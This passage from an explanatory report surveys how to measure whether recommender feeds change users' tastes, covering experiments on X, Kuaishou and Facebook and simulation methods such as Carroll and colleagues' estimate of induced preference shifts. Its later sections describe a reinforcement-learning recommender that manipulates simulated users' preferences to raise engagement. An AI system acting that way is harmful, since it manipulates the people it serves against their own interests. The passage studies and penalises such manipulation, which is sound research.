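Even if nobody leaves and noise does not explain the result, the treated group may pick the outrage video more often because they know more about it. They may recognise the presenter, for example, or have learned that such videos are funnier than their titles suggest. Zielnicki and colleagues cite an experiment on the film site MovieLens in which Guy Aridor and others separated the effect of a recommendation making people aware that a film exists from the effect of it informing them about how much they would enjoy the film.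 Information about enjoyment played a meaningful part, so learning is a serious rival explanation.

An auditor can test whether the feed changed users' knowledge or their tastes by giving information at random. Half of each group would see a preview and a full description of every item before choosing, and the other half would see only the usual thumbnails. Suppose that without the extra information, 30 per cent of the comparison group and 40 per cent of the treated group pick outrage, and that with it the shares are 36 and 40 per cent. The information narrows the gap from ten points to four, which suggests that the comparison group mainly lacked knowledge that the treated group had picked up from its feed. The remaining four points could be a change of taste.

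The treated group may also have learned something that no description can convey, since people often have to watch a kind of video to find out whether they enjoy it. A further test would give everyone in the comparison group a few outrage videos to try before they see the test menu. If this brief trial closes the gap between the groups, the treated group had probably discovered something that the others would have liked all along. If the gap remains after the trial and only months of exposure produce it, a change of taste becomes more likely. Distinguishing the two is still partly a matter of judgement, because the trial also exposes people to the feed's content and could itself change their tastes.

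*Novelty and Primacy* (2021) discusses two common reasons why the effect of a new feature changes during a test. A novelty effect is a burst of interest that wears off, while a primacy effect arises when people need time to get used to something new. To separate lasting changes from brief ones, an auditor can repeat the test menu after a "washout" period in which both groups have the same feed.

Suppose the gap is 10 points when the treatment ends, 7 points two weeks later and 5.5 points after four weeks. Each drop is half the previous one, so if this continues, the gap will approach 4 points. Simionato and colleagues fit such a curve, γ + αe⁻ᵝᵗ, to effects that change during a test, and take γ as the long-term effect. Hohnhold and colleagues likewise found that people's willingness to click on adverts approached a new level roughly exponentially.

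The recommender must not use the old data to personalise the feed during the washout. Otherwise it would keep sending outrage to the treated group, as it kept sending celebrities to the treated users in the sleep campaign. Even a lasting gap may not reflect a difference in taste, because people can remember for months that they enjoy a certain presenter. An auditor would therefore need to repeat the information treatment at the follow-up.

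### Random insertions in an ordinary feed

KuaiRand, a public data set from Kuaishou, records what happened when the app occasionally replaced one video in a viewer's list with a random one from a pool of 7,583. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used it in *When Category Means Move* to audit the app's ordinary logs. They compared how much of each video people watched when the recommender chose it with how much they watched when it was picked at random. To make the comparison fair, they kept only the 12,472 users and 5,486 videos that appeared in both sets of records over 17 days in 2022.

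People watched an average of 34 per cent of a video that the recommender had chosen for them, but only 13 per cent of a random one. The ranking of the 38 categories by this average changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.78 and seven of the top ten categories in common. When the categories were ranked by clicks, the correlation was only 0.44. A dashboard built from the ordinary log would therefore greatly exaggerate how much of a typical video people watch, and the accuracy of its category ranking would depend on whether it used the share watched or clicks.

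Zhang and colleagues attribute 27 per cent of the average gap between categories' figures to the recommender showing some videos more often than others within a category. The remaining 73 per cent arose within individual videos. The recommender may have shown each video to the people most likely to enjoy it, but the gap could also reflect the time of day or the video's place in the list, which the data do not record.

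The insertions also helped correct later figures. The ordinary averages for the last eight days were off by a mean of 0.185 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting a separate correction for each category, learned from the previous nine days, cut the error to 0.025, while a single correction for all categories cut it to 0.053. A small amount of random exposure can therefore help correct a platform's estimates of current interest for at least a week.

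Random insertions like these cannot reveal an induced shift on their own. Kuaishou randomised individual slots in the feed rather than users, so every user saw the ordinary feed with a few random videos in it, and no group had a different history. But a platform could combine insertions with random assignment to two feeds. If both groups received random videos from the same pool, those videos would work as a test menu spread over many weeks, and the groups' responses to them could be compared.

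Such a test would isolate changes in taste less well than a separate menu, because the videos around each insertion would still differ. A viewer who has just watched five outrage videos may skip a sixth even if her general taste for them has grown. In that case the test would underestimate the shift.

### When the groups affect each other

The two-step design assumes that one person's assignment does not change another person's feed. Recommenders tend to break this assumption because they learn from everyone at once. If the treated group watches a lot of outrage, its clicks enter the shared training data, and the recommender may show more outrage to the comparison group. If this raises the comparison group's share on the test menu from 30 to 33 per cent, the measured effect is 7 points instead of 10.

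*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of such leakage in a large commercial system. The platform had promoted recently published content in randomly chosen countries. Engagement with this content was also higher in untreated countries whose viewing had overlapped more with that of the treated countries before the test. Brennan and colleagues call the resulting error "symbiosis bias", because each algorithm learns from data generated by the other.

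Three remedies reduced the bias in simulations. A platform can randomise clusters of similar users, so that people who strongly influence one another's recommendations get the same treatment. It can train each algorithm only on its own group's data. It can also divide the videos as well as the data, so that each group sees only its own half of the catalogue. The last two remedies make the recommenders perform worse because they have less data or fewer videos, and the loss may be greater for one group than for the other.

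Luo and colleagues argue that leakage in the sleep experiment was small, because only a tenth of users received the boost and each user's own history influences their feed most. They also expect that any leakage made the groups more alike, so they treat their estimates as lower bounds.

Leakage can reverse an estimate's sign as well as shrink it. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, compare a recommender that always shows whatever has done best so far with one that also experiments. On its own, the first can get stuck on a mediocre video. When the two share data, it learns from the other's experiments without bearing the losses they cause, and so looks like the better system. The platform may then adopt it for everyone, which ends the experiments and lowers performance. If the worse algorithm is worse because it experiments too much, the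 comparison still ranks the two correctly.

Li and colleagues propose a check that platforms could make as they gradually release a system, which they normally do anyway. If overall performance falls as more users move to the system that appeared to win the test, that system is probably the worse one. Their results concern engagement, but data shared between the test groups would also affect an audit of preferences. A feed that narrows people's interests when it runs alone may narrow them much less in a test, because it keeps receiving data on new discoveries from the comparison group.

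A feed can also affect people by changing what creators make, and a test that randomises individual users largely misses this effect. Hohnhold and colleagues note that randomising users in tests of adverts similarly fails to capture how advertisers and publishers react. On a video platform, creators may change the length, subject or description of their videos to suit the ranking. If outrage did well in every feed, they would make more of it, and the supply of other videos might shrink. When a test covers only 10 per cent of users, creators have little reason to change their videos, and any changes they make reach both groups.

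The two-step design therefore estimates a feed's effect on its viewers while the catalogue stays roughly the same. The effect of giving that feed to everyone could be larger or smaller. Randomising whole countries would allow local creators to respond, since most of their audience would have the same feed. But there are few countries to randomise, and their viewers' tastes may drift apart for many other reasons during the months such a test would take.

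## What have experiments on real users found?

Researchers who experiment with live feeds usually carry out only the first half of the two-step design. They randomly assign people to different feeds, but then measure viewing time, clicks or survey answers instead of choices from a common test menu. Their results are therefore better evidence about behaviour and opinions than about tastes.

### The sleep reminders

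Luo and colleagues studied a sleep-reminder campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded the clips, most under thirty seconds long. The researchers compared 100,000 users from the 10 per cent whose feeds boosted the clips with 100,000 users who kept the ordinary feed. The study is useful here because they followed users for eight weeks after the campaign ended.

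The platform stopped boosting the reminder clips for a user once one had appeared in that user's feed. A reminder reached 18.5 per cent of the treated group, against 2.3 per cent of the control group. The rises of 14.75 per cent in late-night use and 2.18 per cent in total use are averages across the whole treated group, including those who never received a reminder. If the boost affected only people who received a reminder because of it, about 16 per cent of the group accounted for the entire increase. On that assumption, Luo and colleagues estimate that a reminder raised these people's late-night use by 93 per cent during the week, and their total use by 13.5 per cent.

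Those effects are very large for one short clip, but the experiment passed its checks. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week, and so could not receive the boost, used the app equally in both groups. Among people who had not used the app at night the week before, late-night use was slightly lower in the treated group than in the control group, as the campaign intended, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

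After the campaign, the effect on total use dropped to between 0.8 and 1 per cent, and by the seventh week Luo and colleagues could no longer detect it. The effect on late-night use lasted longer, falling from 6.9 per cent in the first week after the campaign to 3.6 per cent in the eighth.

Luo and colleagues attribute this persistence to the recommender. It had shown some viewers so few celebrity videos that it had little evidence of their interest in them until the boost supplied it. To test the explanation, they split the viewing of each category into two parts:

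Videos played = videos recommended × conversion rate

As the previous section described, recommendations moved towards categories that people tend to watch alongside celebrity videos. The conversion rate, which is the share of recommended videos that people play, also rose in 35 of the 38 categories over the eight weeks after the campaign, by at most 1.7 per cent of its starting level.

Luo and colleagues found that conversion did not rise most for celebrity videos and related categories, as it should have if the reminders had worked as adverts for celebrities. They conclude that the recommender had probably become better at choosing videos within each category.

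Luo and colleagues also divided users into fifths by how many celebrity videos the recommender had shown them before the campaign. The celebrity share of recommendations rose by 1.7 per cent in the middle fifth and hardly changed in the top fifth. They had expected this, because the recommender's existing data already identified the keenest fans and was least informative about people in the middle. But the differences between the fifths were not statistically significant, so the result only weakly supports their explanation.

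### Discovery or a changed taste?

The rise in conversion could also mean that people had become keener to watch. Suppose a viewer used to play 31 of every 100 cooking lessons that the app recommended, and now plays 32. The recommender may be choosing better lessons for her, or she may like cooking lessons more. We can't tell which from her log, because the recommended lessons have changed.

The lack of a pattern across categories is evidence against a new taste for celebrities, but not against a greater appetite for short videos in general. Luo and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out a stronger attachment to the platform, but they consider it unlikely, partly because people did not watch more live streams. However, a person could get into the habit of scrolling through short videos without becoming more interested in live streams.

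Another possibility is that some people got used to watching later. In the last two weeks, the treated group still used the app more at night but not detectably more overall. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so later viewing could change the mix of videos without any new information about the viewer's tastes. People may also skip fewer videos late at night, which would raise conversion in most categories at once.

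Over the eight weeks, gaming's share of recommendations rose by 3.9 per cent of its usual level, and celebrity entertainment's by only 0.6 per cent, although the campaign had supposedly revealed an interest in celebrities. Watching later at night might also explain this difference. Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because habits should repeat old viewing patterns instead of rearranging 38 categories. That argument works against a habit of watching certain kinds of video, but is weaker against a habit of staying up late.

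The changes by category are also less certain than they look, because the category tables treat each day of a user's viewing as a separate observation, although one person's days tend to be alike. For total use in the campaign week, this method gives a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.17 per cent, compared with about 0.44 per cent in the weekly analysis, which has one observation per user.

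The experiment is good evidence that a brief change to a feed can alter behaviour for two months. Its results are consistent with users discovering a taste they already had, developing a new one or forming a new habit. Randomly inserting videos into both groups' feeds during those eight weeks could have shown whether the treated group had become more willing than the other group to watch the same videos.

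### Paying people to use their phones less

The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested for habits of this kind in *Digital Addiction*, a 2022 paper. They paid randomly chosen smartphone users to spend less time on social media. These users kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that using social media today makes people want to use it more later.

The economists also offered some users a tool for setting limits on their own future screen time. The tool substantially reduced their use, even though they could have cut down without it. This suggests that they had been spending more time on the apps than they wanted to. Using a model fitted to the results, the economists estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use.

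The payments are a cleaner test of habit than the sleep reminders, because they changed how much people used the apps without promoting any particular content. But the feed could still partly explain why the effect lasted. After several weeks with little data about someone, a recommender may choose less appealing posts when she comes back. The experiment also measured time on apps, so it cannot show whether people's tastes in videos or posts changed.

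### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Opinions are easier to compare than viewing, since researchers can ask everyone the same questions whichever feed they used. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, with 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. At the start, 76 per cent used the algorithmic feed, which ranks posts and adds some from accounts the user doesn't follow. The others had chosen the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

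Among the 1,206 people who began with the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up with more conservative opinions than those who did not. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of the others. Those who switched also scored 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of all the questions on policy and current news. The effect seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

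Among the 3,759 people who began with the algorithm, turning it off changed the index by 0.017 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This group was three times as large as the other, so a small sample does not explain the result. Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off detectably changed which party people supported or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other (affective polarisation).

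One explanation for the asymmetry is that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm, so they still see many posts from those accounts after turning it off. Gauthier and colleagues had lists of followed accounts for 2,387 participants. Among those who began with the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of the people who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, against 8.0 per cent of those who did not switch. A smaller group of 599 participants ran a browser extension at the end of the experiment that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Among those who began with the chronological feed, people who switched to the algorithm had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who did not switch.

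The two starting groups may also react differently to the same posts. The algorithmic feed is X's default, so people on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but an unrecorded trait, such as a desire for control, could still explain it. A further experiment could switch the algorithm on for a random half of chronological users and later switch it off, so that the same people went through both changes.

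The new follows may not reflect a change in taste. The algorithm may have introduced people to activists they would always have liked, while people on the chronological feed never came across them. The survey answers are better evidence, because everyone chose from the same answers to the same questions. They show that the feed shifted people's stated opinions. It is uncertain how long the shift lasts, because participants stayed on their assigned feeds until they had answered.

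### The 2020 election experiments

Before the X experiment, the main evidence came from Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and other academics, working with the platforms' owner, Meta, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, people used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. They measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the change.

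Those results match what happened when people on X turned the algorithm off. They are evidence that a few months without the algorithm did little to change political attitudes in 2020, but they are weak evidence against earlier influence, because participants had already used the algorithm and could keep following accounts it had shown them.

Other experiments have tested the effect of leaving a platform altogether. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised. In a similar experiment during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who deactivate an account lose the posts from accounts they follow as well as the ranking, so these effects may come from the platform as a whole and not from its algorithm.

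Simulations have not yet resolved the question of persistence. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models what would happen if X's users switched to a chronological feed in which they could see only accounts they had already reposted. Engagement falls on average but spreads more evenly across those accounts. The model keeps users' behavioural parameters at the values fitted to the original data, so it leaves out any effect of the switch on how they respond to what they see.

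### Reranking hostile posts

An algorithmic feed differs from a chronological one in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference causes an effect. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed only one kind of content. *Science* published the experiment in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

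The 1,256 participants were American users of X who identified as Democrats or Republicans. They installed a browser extension that could reorder their algorithmic feeds as the page loaded, without X's help. A language model scored political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. After three days with the ordinary feed, the extension moved hostile posts down for some people and added more of them for others. Control groups kept the ordinary feed. The reranking lasted seven days, in the months before the 2024 election.

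On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each effect is about as large as three years of change in American partisan feeling. The estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees, but the two experiments support each other because their effects go in opposite directions.

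The reranking did not significantly change time on X, the number of visits or the rates of liking and reposting. A platform that tracked only engagement would therefore have missed the effect on attitudes. With the sleep reminders, by contrast, engagement rose, but there was no direct evidence of a change in what people wanted.

The result is consistent with the seven-week X experiment, which found no effect on affective polarisation. Moving hostile posts down cut exposure to them by 91 per cent. Switching between X's two feeds changes many kinds of content, so any effect of hostile posts may have been too small to detect there.

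The final survey came the day after the reranking ended, so it is uncertain how long the warmer or colder feelings lasted. In surveys placed in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling less angry and sad, but the final survey found no significant difference in emotions. Piccardi and colleagues think the emotional effects were short-lived. The final survey also used a coarser scale and asked about the whole previous week, which may have made a small effect harder to detect.

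Two newer controlled experiments measured what people consumed instead of how they felt. According to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), personalised rankings that reward engagement led people to consume more ideologically extreme material and divided the audience more sharply. This could happen even if people's tastes stayed fixed, because people tend to pick what a ranking puts near the top. The experiments tested personalisation and the reward for engagement together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

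### Recommendations that move ratings

A recommender's predicted rating can also influence how people rate something they have just watched. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments. In one, 206 people watched the same episode of a television comedy. Some saw a made-up prediction that they would give it 1.5 stars out of five, others saw a prediction of 4.5, and a control group saw none. People who saw the high prediction rated the episode about 0.7 standard deviations higher than people who saw the low one.

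Psychologists call this "anchoring", because people adjust their answers too little from a number they have just seen. Adomavicius and colleagues found that the effect grew in proportion to the distortion in the prediction. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were responding to more than the number itself.

Whether the prediction appeared before or after the episode made no detectable difference. A prediction shown afterwards cannot have changed how much people laughed while watching, so it must have changed how they judged the episode in retrospect or how they translated that judgement into stars. The experiment shows a shift in stated ratings, but it did not test whether people who saw the high prediction were more likely to choose the comedy again.

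Anchoring can still mislead a recommender that learns from ratings. Suppose a viewer would have given a film 3 stars, but the system predicts 4.5, so she gives it 3.5. The system's error then appears to be 1 star instead of 1.5, and the inflated rating enters the training data. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a later paper, uses laboratory experiments to test whether different ways of displaying predictions can prevent anchoring.

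### Engagement against stated preference

If ratings and clicks can both mislead, researchers might instead ask people whether they want to see a post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The users then saw these posts in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see more like it.

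Overall, people liked the algorithm's posts slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political posts less, by 0.18. The algorithm's posts also expressed more anger and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, and people said they felt worse about those opponents after reading the posts. Twitter had found in its own tests that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. These results fit the distinction that Kleinberg and colleagues draw between what people consume on impulse and what they want on reflection.

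Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten posts each person most wanted to see. Its posts were less angry and less partisan than those in the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it left out posts from the other side. Posts attacking the reader's opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. The third feed could draw on only about twenty posts, half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen, so it is limited evidence of what a platform could do with all its posts.

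This study measured a gap between engagement and stated preference on a single occasion. It did not give people different feeds for a period and then compare them, so it cannot show whether the algorithm had changed what they wanted. Years of using Twitter may have partly shaped their stated preferences. The chronological feed is also not a neutral baseline because, as Milli and colleagues point out and the later experiment on X confirmed, the algorithm influences which accounts people follow.

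Ordinary product tests seldom measure whether recommendations change users' preferences. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes an A/B test in the mobile app of the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, where personalised recommendations increased engagement and made it easier for readers to navigate. The researchers regard such results as good predictors of long-term loyalty, but they had not yet measured whether readers stayed, and they did not measure changes in taste.

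### Which results show a shift?

Two of the experiments on X carry out both steps of the two-step design for political attitudes, using survey questions instead of a test menu. None of the experiments does this for tastes in videos or posts.

| Experiment | Users and length | Comparison | Measured | Induced shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | 1,206 for 7 weeks | Chronological feed | Stated attitudes, accounts followed | Shown for attitudes |
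| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 for 7 days | X's ordinary algorithmic feed | Stated feelings, engagement | Shown for feelings; no effect on engagement |
| Adomavicius and colleagues | Three laboratory experiments | Different predictions or none | Stated ratings | Shown for ratings, not for later choices |
| Luo and colleagues | 200,000 for 1 week, then 8 weeks of follow-up | Ordinary feed | Exposure, behaviour | Fits a shift, but also fits discovery |
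| Allcott, Gentzkow and Song | Smartphone users, during and after payments | No payment | Time on apps | Fits a habit of use |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | 3,759 for 7 weeks | Algorithmic feed | Stated attitudes, accounts followed | None detected |
| Guess and others, 2020 | Facebook and Instagram users for up to 3 months | Algorithmic feed | Stated attitudes, engagement | None detected for attitudes |
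| Milli and colleagues | 806 on one occasion | Chronological feed | Stated preferences, feelings | Not tested |

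## Can shifts be estimated before a recommender is released?

The experiments described so far had to expose people to a feed to measure its effects on them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed forecasting such effects from the logs that a platform already has. Earlier simulations, such as those of user tampering and narrowing feeds, used rules that researchers had written for how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues tried to learn those rules from data and then simulate the same users under a new recommender.

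### From logs to simulated users

The method represents a person's preferences at step t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the item she chooses as a matching list of features, xₜ. As in the Netflix model, the value she gets from the item is the dot product of the two lists, xₜ · uₜ. Since nobody observes uₜ, Carroll and colleagues connect it to choices with the logit rule, in which the probability of choosing an item is proportional to exp(β xₜ · uₜ). A larger scale parameter β means less noise in the choices. They assume that the analyst knows this rule, including β.

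The analyst then trains a neural network on records of what the app showed each person and what she chose. The network takes a person's history so far and produces a probability distribution over her next preferences. The logit rule turns this distribution into a prediction of her choice from the next menu, and training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the recorded choices.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the analyst starts with a real person's history and has the recommender pick a menu. The network predicts the person's preferences, and the analyst uses them to simulate a choice from the menu, then adds that choice to the history before the recommender picks the next menu. Repeating this process many times gives a range of possible futures for that person.

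By the time a user makes her later choices, the old recommender may already have changed what she wants. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second network to infer her initial preferences from those choices, and a third to simulate how those preferences would have developed under another feed.

### Distance from a "safe shift"

Carroll and colleagues choose some ways preferences could develop over time that they consider fairly safe, and flag any recommender that moves people's preferences far from these baselines. They do this instead of defining which changes are harmful. In one baseline, everyone keeps their initial preferences. In another, preferences develop as they would under a random feed, which roughly stands in for having no recommender. Choosing between these baselines is partly a moral decision.

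If sₜ stands for the preferences on the safe path, the distance is

D = sum over all steps t of E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ]

In words, the analyst works out how much more a person values each item they choose under the new recommender than they would have on the safe path, and adds up the differences. E is the average over possible futures.

Suppose a viewer watches a cooking lesson on each of two evenings under the new feed, and values the first at 2 and the second at 4. With her initial preferences, she would have valued each at 1, so her distance from those preferences is (2 − 1) + (4 − 1) = 4. If a random feed would have led her to value the lessons at 1 and 2, her distance from the preferences under that feed is (2 − 1) + (4 − 2) = 3.

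The formula counts only the items she chooses. If she also lost all interest in news during those months but never picked a news report, the distance would stay the same. The distance can also be negative, when the items she picks would have suited her better on the safe path than they do now.

### A simulation that rewards manipulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could compare its estimates with true preferences only in simulation. They represented each user's preferences and each item as a direction on a circle, and a user valued an item most when the two directions matched. Users expected future feeds to resemble the current one and drifted towards preferences that such feeds would satisfy more easily.

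The researchers gave the circle two regions that attract preferences. Users made less noisy choices there, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The stronger region lay at 270 degrees, where β was 4, and the weaker at 80 degrees, where β was 1. Users started at around 130 degrees. Under a random feed they tended to drift to the weaker region, but a recommender that could move them to the stronger one would get more engagement.

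The training data consisted of 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each. Carroll and colleagues then compared a myopic recommender, which maximised only the next step's engagement, with a long-horizon one trained by reinforcement learning. They also trained penalised versions, whose reward gave equal weight to engagement and to the value of the same choices under each set of safe preferences. These are the average totals per user when the researchers used the true preferences for both training and scoring:

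| Recommender | Engagement | Same choices, scored by initial preferences | Same choices, scored by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Penalised myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Penalised long-horizon | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but its users gained nothing from what they chose, judged by their initial preferences. Its distance from those preferences was 7.49 − (−0.08) = 7.57, about twice the myopic system's 3.72. The penalty reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by 30 per cent and lowered the distance to −0.93.

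These results show that the metric can detect manipulation when a system manipulates people and the analyst knows their preferences. They don't show how often real recommenders manipulate people, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to do so. Users in that setting also had to pick something from every menu and could never leave the app.

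The researchers also scored four long-horizon systems, two penalised and two not, using the network's estimates in place of true preferences. Both penalised systems still scored well above both unpenalised ones on the combined score, although the two penalised systems, whose true scores were close, swapped places. The estimated sizes of the shifts were less reliable. For the unpenalised long-horizon system in the table, the estimated distance was 4.30 from initial preferences (true value 7.57) and 3.53 from the random-feed path (true value 8.58). An auditor relying on these estimates would have ranked that system correctly but missed about half of the shift it caused. For a system that had trained on the network's simulated users, the estimate was closer, at 7.29 against a true 7.64.

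### Does good prediction find the right preferences?

On a real platform there are no true preferences to compare with the estimates, so their accuracy depends on the assumed choice rule. Carroll and colleagues argue that such an assumption is nearly unavoidable. Without it, an analyst would have to learn from choices alone both how preferences change and how they produce choices, and the standard algorithms for such problems need assumptions that real users are unlikely to meet.

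They also argue that prediction errors can reveal a wrong rule. When they gave the network incorrect values of β, its preference estimates stayed close to the best possible, and larger errors in β led to worse predictions of choices it had not trained on. An analyst could therefore try several rules and keep the one that predicts best.

This check works only if the wrong rule predicts worse than the right one. Pólya's urn and its counterpart with fixed tastes predict every choice equally well. For example, after two evenings of football, both give a viewer a 3/4 chance of picking football again. In the urn, her taste has moved from 1/2 to 3/4, while with fixed tastes only the analyst's knowledge of it has changed. A network trained to predict the next choice would score the same with either account. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that several beliefs about preferences can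 imply the same choices, so the right one "might be unidentifiable". They did not find this a problem in their simulation, where the network could describe preferences only as a mixture of bell curves around the circle. That restriction suited the simulated users but may not suit real ones.

Random menus can separate the two accounts, and the simulated logs contained many of them. In half of the histories, each menu centred on a randomly chosen type of content, and in the other half, four in five menus were the same as those of the random feed. The logs of a platform that targets its users contain far less random variation. Even with random menus, the analyst must still decide whether a changed response reflects taste, knowledge or carelessness, and the method again relies on the choice rule to do this.

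### Feeds that the logs do not cover

A forecast also needs logs that resemble the feeds it simulates. Weighting a log has a similar requirement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains it for a method that YouTube tested for training a new recommender on an old one's logs. The old recommender must have had some chance of showing every video that the new one would show. A simulation will produce an estimate even when the logs contain no similar feeds, which makes the missing data easier to overlook.

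When the effect builds up over time, the data must cover sequences of menus as well as each menu. Suppose the old recommender fills a viewer's feed with cooking on one day in ten, at random. The chance that a given ten days in a row are all cooking days is one in ten billion, so the network has to extrapolate from much shorter runs to simulate ten straight days of cooking. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will be varied enough because they come from many recommenders, but they expect that modeling real users will take much more data than modeling simulated ones.

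Zielnicki and colleagues note that their Netflix model cannot simulate titles that the platform does not yet carry, because it learns each title's characteristics from what members watch. If a new recommender encourages creators to make different videos, a model fitted to the old catalogue cannot simulate those videos either.

In these models, preferences are also whatever drives the next choice, and Carroll and colleagues accept that this leaves out what people want in the long run. In *Constructive Alignment*, a theoretical proposal, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and argue that designers should limit how AI systems influence the development of all four. That would extend the idea of a safe shift well beyond the next click, but someone's values are even harder to infer from a log of clicks than her taste in videos is.

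### Clicks on old favourites

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, take a simpler approach to initial preferences. Before any recommendations begin, they show a simulated user every item on its own and record the probability that she clicks on it. The items with the highest probabilities are her favourites. Their manipulation score for a ranked list then combines a fall in the share of clicks that go to favourites with a rise in the overall click rate:

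Score = exp((F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F) + (C − C₀)/(C + C₀))

F is the favourites' share of clicks and C is the click rate. F₀ and C₀ are their values when the list follows the user's initial preferences. Either fraction counts as zero if it is negative, so a score of 1 means no manipulation.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on a model of user clicks fitted to search logs. Ordering the lists to maximise clicks raised the click rate from 19.6 to 23.2 per cent, while the favourites' share of clicks fell from 83.8 to 55.0 per cent. The average score was 1.38, compared with 1.12 to 1.15 for three ordinary ranking algorithms trained on a mixture of data from both kinds of list.

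The test used one list per user, so nobody's tastes had time to change. The order of the items affected clicks, and Zhu and colleagues count this as a change of preference because they assume that behaviour accurately reflects what a person prefers at that moment. For an audit of induced shifts, the score is better read as a measure of how much a ranking can influence present choices.

Their other metric, Preference Shift, does measure change over time, by comparing a user's ranked list of favourites before and after a series of recommendations. It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. On a click model fitted to data from the Chinese games company NetEase, a system trained to maximise clicks produced a shift of 0.774, but always ranking items by initial preferences also produced a shift of 0.650. If that ranking is the comparison feed, the induced shift is only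 the difference, 0.124.

Even this difference is hard to interpret. The model adds each simulated click to the user's history and uses the history to predict her next click. A good click predictor would use the history this way even for people with fixed tastes, because past clicks are evidence of what they like. Zhu and colleagues tested how a model responds to a changed history, but they conclude that recommenders can manipulate real users.

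### Is it getting harder to leave a category?

The "Barrier-to-Exit" metric requires no simulation and no model of choice. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) introduced it in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* to measure how much effort people must make to show a recommender that their interests have changed. They demonstrated it on ratings from the film site MovieLens, and Rystrøm (2023) applied it to Amazon book ratings in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*

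For each reader and period, Rystrøm multiplies every rating by the book's relevance to a category, such as thrillers, and adds up the results to get a score. The reader's normal range is the average of her recent scores, plus or minus two standard deviations. Her preference counts as changed when her score goes from above this range to below it, and the barrier is the sum of the scores in between. For example, scores of 6, 5 and 4 on the way down give a barrier of 15, while a single score of 5 gives a barrier of 5.

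The data covered about 51 million ratings by 15 million readers between 1998 and 2018, but the metric could be calculated for only about 50,000 readers, who had enough ratings and a large enough change. Rystrøm's statistical model adjusted for how many ratings each reader made during the change, and for lasting differences between readers and between categories. The barrier grew by about 1.8 per cent a year, or 43 per cent over twenty years.

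Rystrøm says the study provides no "smoking gun" for manipulation. The data lack browsing and purchases, which Amazon's recommender relies on heavily, and people who rate many books may differ from other customers. The data also include few observations from the early years, which makes the long-run trend less certain.

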